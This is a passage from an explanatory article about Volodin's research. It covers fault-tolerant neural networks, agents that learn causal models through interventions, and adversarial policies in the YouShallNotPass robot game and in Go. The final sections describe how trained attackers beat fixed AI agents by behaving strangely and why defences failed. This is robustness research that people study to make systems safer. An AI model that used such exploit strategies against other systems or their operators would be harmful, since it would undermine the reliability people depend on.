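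European law gives regulators a power over platforms that Tournesol never had. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including YouTube, to assess the risks that their recommender systems pose to society and to offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple way to choose such a feed, and to stop the apps from switching back automatically. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommender system, broke the Act.

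A right to choose a different feed helps only those who use it. Vendrov had guessed that 99% of Facebook's users never use such settings, partly out of laziness and partly because they don't trust the settings to work as described. A platform can also satisfy the rule on profiling by showing the newest posts first, regardless of whether they are worth anyone's time.

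## Volodin's research on robust neural networks and agents

Besides building Tournesol, Volodin worked on three studies of robustness in learned systems.

### Networks that lose neurons

Most neural networks run as software on ordinary chips. Neuromorphic hardware instead makes each neuron a physical component, which could make computation much faster, but the components are small and unreliable. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Andrei Kucharavy and Volodin wanted to guarantee that a network on such hardware would keep working when some neurons failed, and published their method in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*. Their names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what.

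In their model, each neuron crashes independently with a small probability p and outputs zero. A network's loss measures how wrong its answers are. The network is (ε, δ)-fault tolerant if the probability that crashes increase its loss by ε or more is at most δ. An engineer would set ε to the largest increase in loss they could accept and δ to the highest probability they could accept of exceeding it.

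Checking this exactly means trying every possible set of dead neurons, about 10³⁰ sets for a layer of 100 neurons. Earlier bounds avoided this search by assuming the worst case, but they grow exponentially with the number of layers and are usually far too pessimistic for random failures.

The damage from crashes depends on how many neurons the network's output relies on. Suppose 1,000 neurons each send out 1, the network outputs their average, and each neuron crashes with probability p = 0.001. On average, one neuron crashes and the output falls to 0.999. If the network instead copies a single neuron, its average output is still 0.999, but any given output is either 1, with probability 0.999, or 0. The variance of the error is about p/n for the average over n neurons, or one in a million, and about p for the single neuron, or one in a thousand. An error of 0.01 or more occurs about once in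 nine million trials in the first network and once in a thousand in the second.

The main theorem extends this reasoning to networks with many layers. It assumes that failures are rare, with p no higher than about 0.001, that each layer has at least a hundred or so neurons, and that neighbouring neurons compute nearly the same thing, so that widening a layer only makes it finer-grained. The mean error is then roughly p times the sum of the effects of losing each neuron alone, and the variance is roughly p times the sum of the squares of those effects. Doubling the width of a layer halves each effect, which halves the variance and leaves the mean unchanged. Computing the mean and variance takes about as long as running the network once.

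The assumption about neighbouring neurons is the most demanding. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, so the team added a penalty that pushes neighbours towards similar weights. The approximation also requires smooth activation functions, so it fails for ReLU, a popular one with a sharp corner.

The team used Chebyshev's inequality to turn the mean and variance into a guarantee. The inequality holds for any distribution, so the guarantee is very cautious. In the example with 1,000 neurons, it is only that an error of 0.01 or more occurs at most 1.2% of the time. Running several copies of the network and taking the median of their answers gives a much stronger guarantee, because the median can be badly wrong only if at least half of the copies are. If three copies each fail 1.2% of the time, two or more fail at once only about 0.04% of the time. With five copies, a majority fails about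 0.002% of the time. Tournesol's scores also resist a few extreme opinions because of this property of the median.

This works only if the copies fail independently and each one fails less than half the time (the team required less than a third). The median also can't remove an error that all the copies share.

The team tested its formulas on small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It trained them with ten levels of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and so prepares a network for crashes. A good measure of fault tolerance should therefore rank the networks by how much dropout they had. The variance formula put only 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order. The formula for the mean error misordered 40.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance, probably because training brings the mean error close to zero, as the team proved, which leaves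 little to rank by. Ranking the networks by the error measured after crashing neurons misordered 5.6% of pairs, so the variance formula did at least as well as the experiment it was meant to replace.

However, the neurons in this test failed 5% of the time, at least fifty times the rate the theory assumes. The result is encouraging for comparing two networks, since the formula worked far outside its intended range, but it is weak evidence for the guarantee. A separate test came closer to checking the guarantee. The team asked for at most a one-in-100,000 chance of adding 0.009 to the loss, and its algorithm calculated that this required 500 neurons in the first layer and 20 copies of the network.

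Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed how widely a network spreads its work across neurons without changing its method of calculation. Their networks had 256 neurons in the first hidden layer and learned to add numbers that wrap round at 31, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. Standard training concentrated the work in the equivalent of 154 neurons, and giving every neuron a learning signal of equal size raised this to 254. When the researchers deleted random neurons, up to 80% of the layer, accuracy averaged 77.0% for the spread-out network and 67.4% for the concentrated one. However, the spread-out network took 1,540 rounds of training to learn subtraction, while the concentrated one took 640, largely because the concentrated network had idle neurons it could use.

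### Causal models misled by coincidence

An agent can succeed at a task without understanding it. To balance a pole on a cart, it only has to push the cart towards the side where the pole is leaning, and it doesn't need to know what the pole weighs. Volodin wrote in a forum comment, "Solving the environment is simpler than understanding it". This becomes a problem when circumstances change. Volodin and colleagues give the example of someone who hears a rooster before every sunrise and comes to rely on it to predict sunrise. Moving somewhere without roosters would correct the mistake, because the sun would still rise there.

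At Google, Volodin, Nevan Wichers and Jeremy Nixon tried to make an agent seek out such corrections. They built a simple grid game in which the agent's health falls at every step and eating food restores it. The agent can also collect keys, which open chests and earn a reward, and press a button that switches a lamp on and off. On one map the agent must pick up a key before it can reach the food, so it usually has a key when its health rises. They also made the food signal unreliable, so that it sometimes showed food where there was none. A model that learns from ordinary play therefore predicts health better if it takes the key into account, even though the key has no effect on health.

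The model is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature of the game to the features it affects. Volodin and colleagues define the right graph as

G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

Here π is a policy, or way of behaving, and L is the graph's average prediction error under that policy. For each graph, one finds the policy that gives the highest error, then picks the graph for which that highest error is lowest.

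If the food signal is wrong 10% of the time, a graph that relies on food is also wrong 10% of the time, whatever the agent does. A graph that relies on the key is wrong only when the agent eats without one. If that happens once in a thousand meals, the key graph's error rate is a hundred times lower. But an agent can make the key graph wrong every time by always getting rid of its keys before eating. The key graph's worst-case error rate is therefore 100%, against 10% for the food graph, so the definition favours the food graph.

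This definition depends on what the agent can do. If nobody could ever get away from roosters, a graph that used crowing to predict the sunrise would never fail, so it would meet the definition. The definition therefore identifies the safest predictor for a particular agent, which may not be the true cause.

Nobody can try every behaviour, so the researchers trained the agent to look for damaging ones. The program fitted a graph to the data so far, rewarded the agent for testing it, added the new data and fitted the graph again. The researchers compared three rewards. The agent received the "loss" reward whenever the graph predicted badly. The "edge" reward tested one arrow at a time. For an arrow from keys to health, the agent received it for having many keys and low health at once. The agent received the "node" reward for setting one feature to a chosen value, such as holding no keys, while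 otherwise behaving much as before.

On a map with randomly placed items, the agent needed none of these interventions, because random play was enough to break the coincidence. On the map with the key before the food, random play and play aimed at the game's own reward hardly ever led to the right graph. The agent found it more often with the new rewards, and the loss reward worked best. The edge and node methods learned quickly only after they had picked the right arrow or feature, and they stopped working well as the game became more complicated. On a larger map, with food near the key and the chest far away, the program never found the right graph without these interventions.

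Each setting had ten runs, enough to tell a method that often works from one that almost never does, but too few to measure small differences between methods.

The researchers also made the program's task easier by choosing its features by hand, so it never had to learn to detect keys or food in the picture. Because the model was linear and could only add up weighted features, they supplied ready-made combinations such as "food is present and the agent has a key". The supplied features included both the right answer and the tempting wrong one. The team planned to have the program learn its own features next, and Volodin (2021) addressed the problem of learning simple, interpretable representations in the master's thesis that followed, *CauseOccam*. Gleave was the thesis's external examiner.

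Volodin and colleagues expected causal models to make agents more robust when conditions change. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the benefit of interventions than for that of causal graphs. The more the agents that produced the data deviated from simply pursuing their goals, the fewer errors the resulting graph contained (a correlation of −0.75) and the fewer errors the model made when predicting unfamiliar situations (−0.48). More accurate graphs were also associated with more accurate predictions, but not after controlling for this deviation. Supplying a graph did not significantly improve three of the four methods tested and made the fourth worse.

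### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

YouShallNotPass is a simulated game between two humanoid robots. The runner wins by crossing a line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins by stopping it. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against a fixed runner, and it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner, whose moves depended partly on the blocker's posture, lost control of its own body. This stopped working when the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, but that is a poor defence in general, because the normal blocker then won 78% of games.

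Retraining the runner against the strange blocker helped only against that blocker. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack, they found another blocker that beat the retrained runner.

During the Berkeley internship, Volodin looked for a defence that would also work against blockers the runner had never faced. Training usually updates both players at every step, so neither has long to learn a good response to the other. Volodin instead trained one player in a long burst while the other stayed fixed, then swapped them, and made the bursts exponentially longer. CHAI's software for the project could also set several new blockers against one runner. The runner played half its games against the normal blocker, because a runner that trains only against strange opponents forgets how to play against ordinary ones.

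With one new blocker, the players' results swung at first and then settled. With five new blockers, the runner usually lost, which Volodin attributed to it facing six different opponents with a network no bigger than any one of theirs. These five blockers were also weak against runners from the other experiment, so Volodin left them and their runners out of the later analysis.

The project produced new attacks. Some blockers did the splits or dropped onto their backs, and others sat and jumped or knocked the runner down with a hand. One group won by tripping the runner, and another won without touching it. But Volodin found no general defence, and longer bursts did not reliably make the runner more robust.

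Training against more opponents might have helped. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained agents against up to 80 opponents in a simpler game of laser tag. An attacker needed almost twice as much training to find a winning strategy against these agents as against one that had learned by playing itself. But the defence took about 80 times as much computing power, and attackers that kept training still won eventually.

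Volodin also recorded which players beat which, and found cycles. In one cycle, a blocker beat a runner, which beat a second blocker, which beat a second runner, which beat the first blocker. As in rock-paper-scissors, such players can't be ranked from best to worst. Volodin took this as a sign that there might be no perfect runner, and that doing better against some opponents might mean doing worse against others.

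The evidence for the cycles is not very strong. Volodin measured the strength of each win as its distance from an even score, divided by 50%. The weakest link had a strength of 8%, which is a win rate of 54%. A player with no real advantage would do at least that well about a quarter of the time over 100 games, but less than 1% of the time over 1,000 games, the number Gleave and colleagues used for each pairing. Even with 1,000 games, comparing many players means checking many possible cycles, and luck alone may complete one.

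A genuine cycle also wouldn't rule out a runner that nobody can exploit. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three, the old cycle would remain, but the game would have a best move. A runner that beats every blocker might likewise exist even if nobody has trained it. Even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random among the three moves can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. The cycles are still a reason to doubt that players have a fixed level of skill.

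Volodin also argued that no procedure could produce a perfect defence in every game, because finding the best response to an arbitrary opponent is uncomputable. This is true of games in general but has little bearing on one short game between small neural networks.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) have since tested alternating training on a larger scale, in the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025, they tried to protect programs that play better than any human but lose to simple tricks. They trained a program on hand-made examples of a known trick, trained attacker and defender in turn, and changed the design of the network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but the researchers could still beat all of them by training new attackers. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, a program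 trained for nine alternating rounds lost 81% of its games to one new attacker when the program used 512 steps of search per move, and 4% when it used 4,096.
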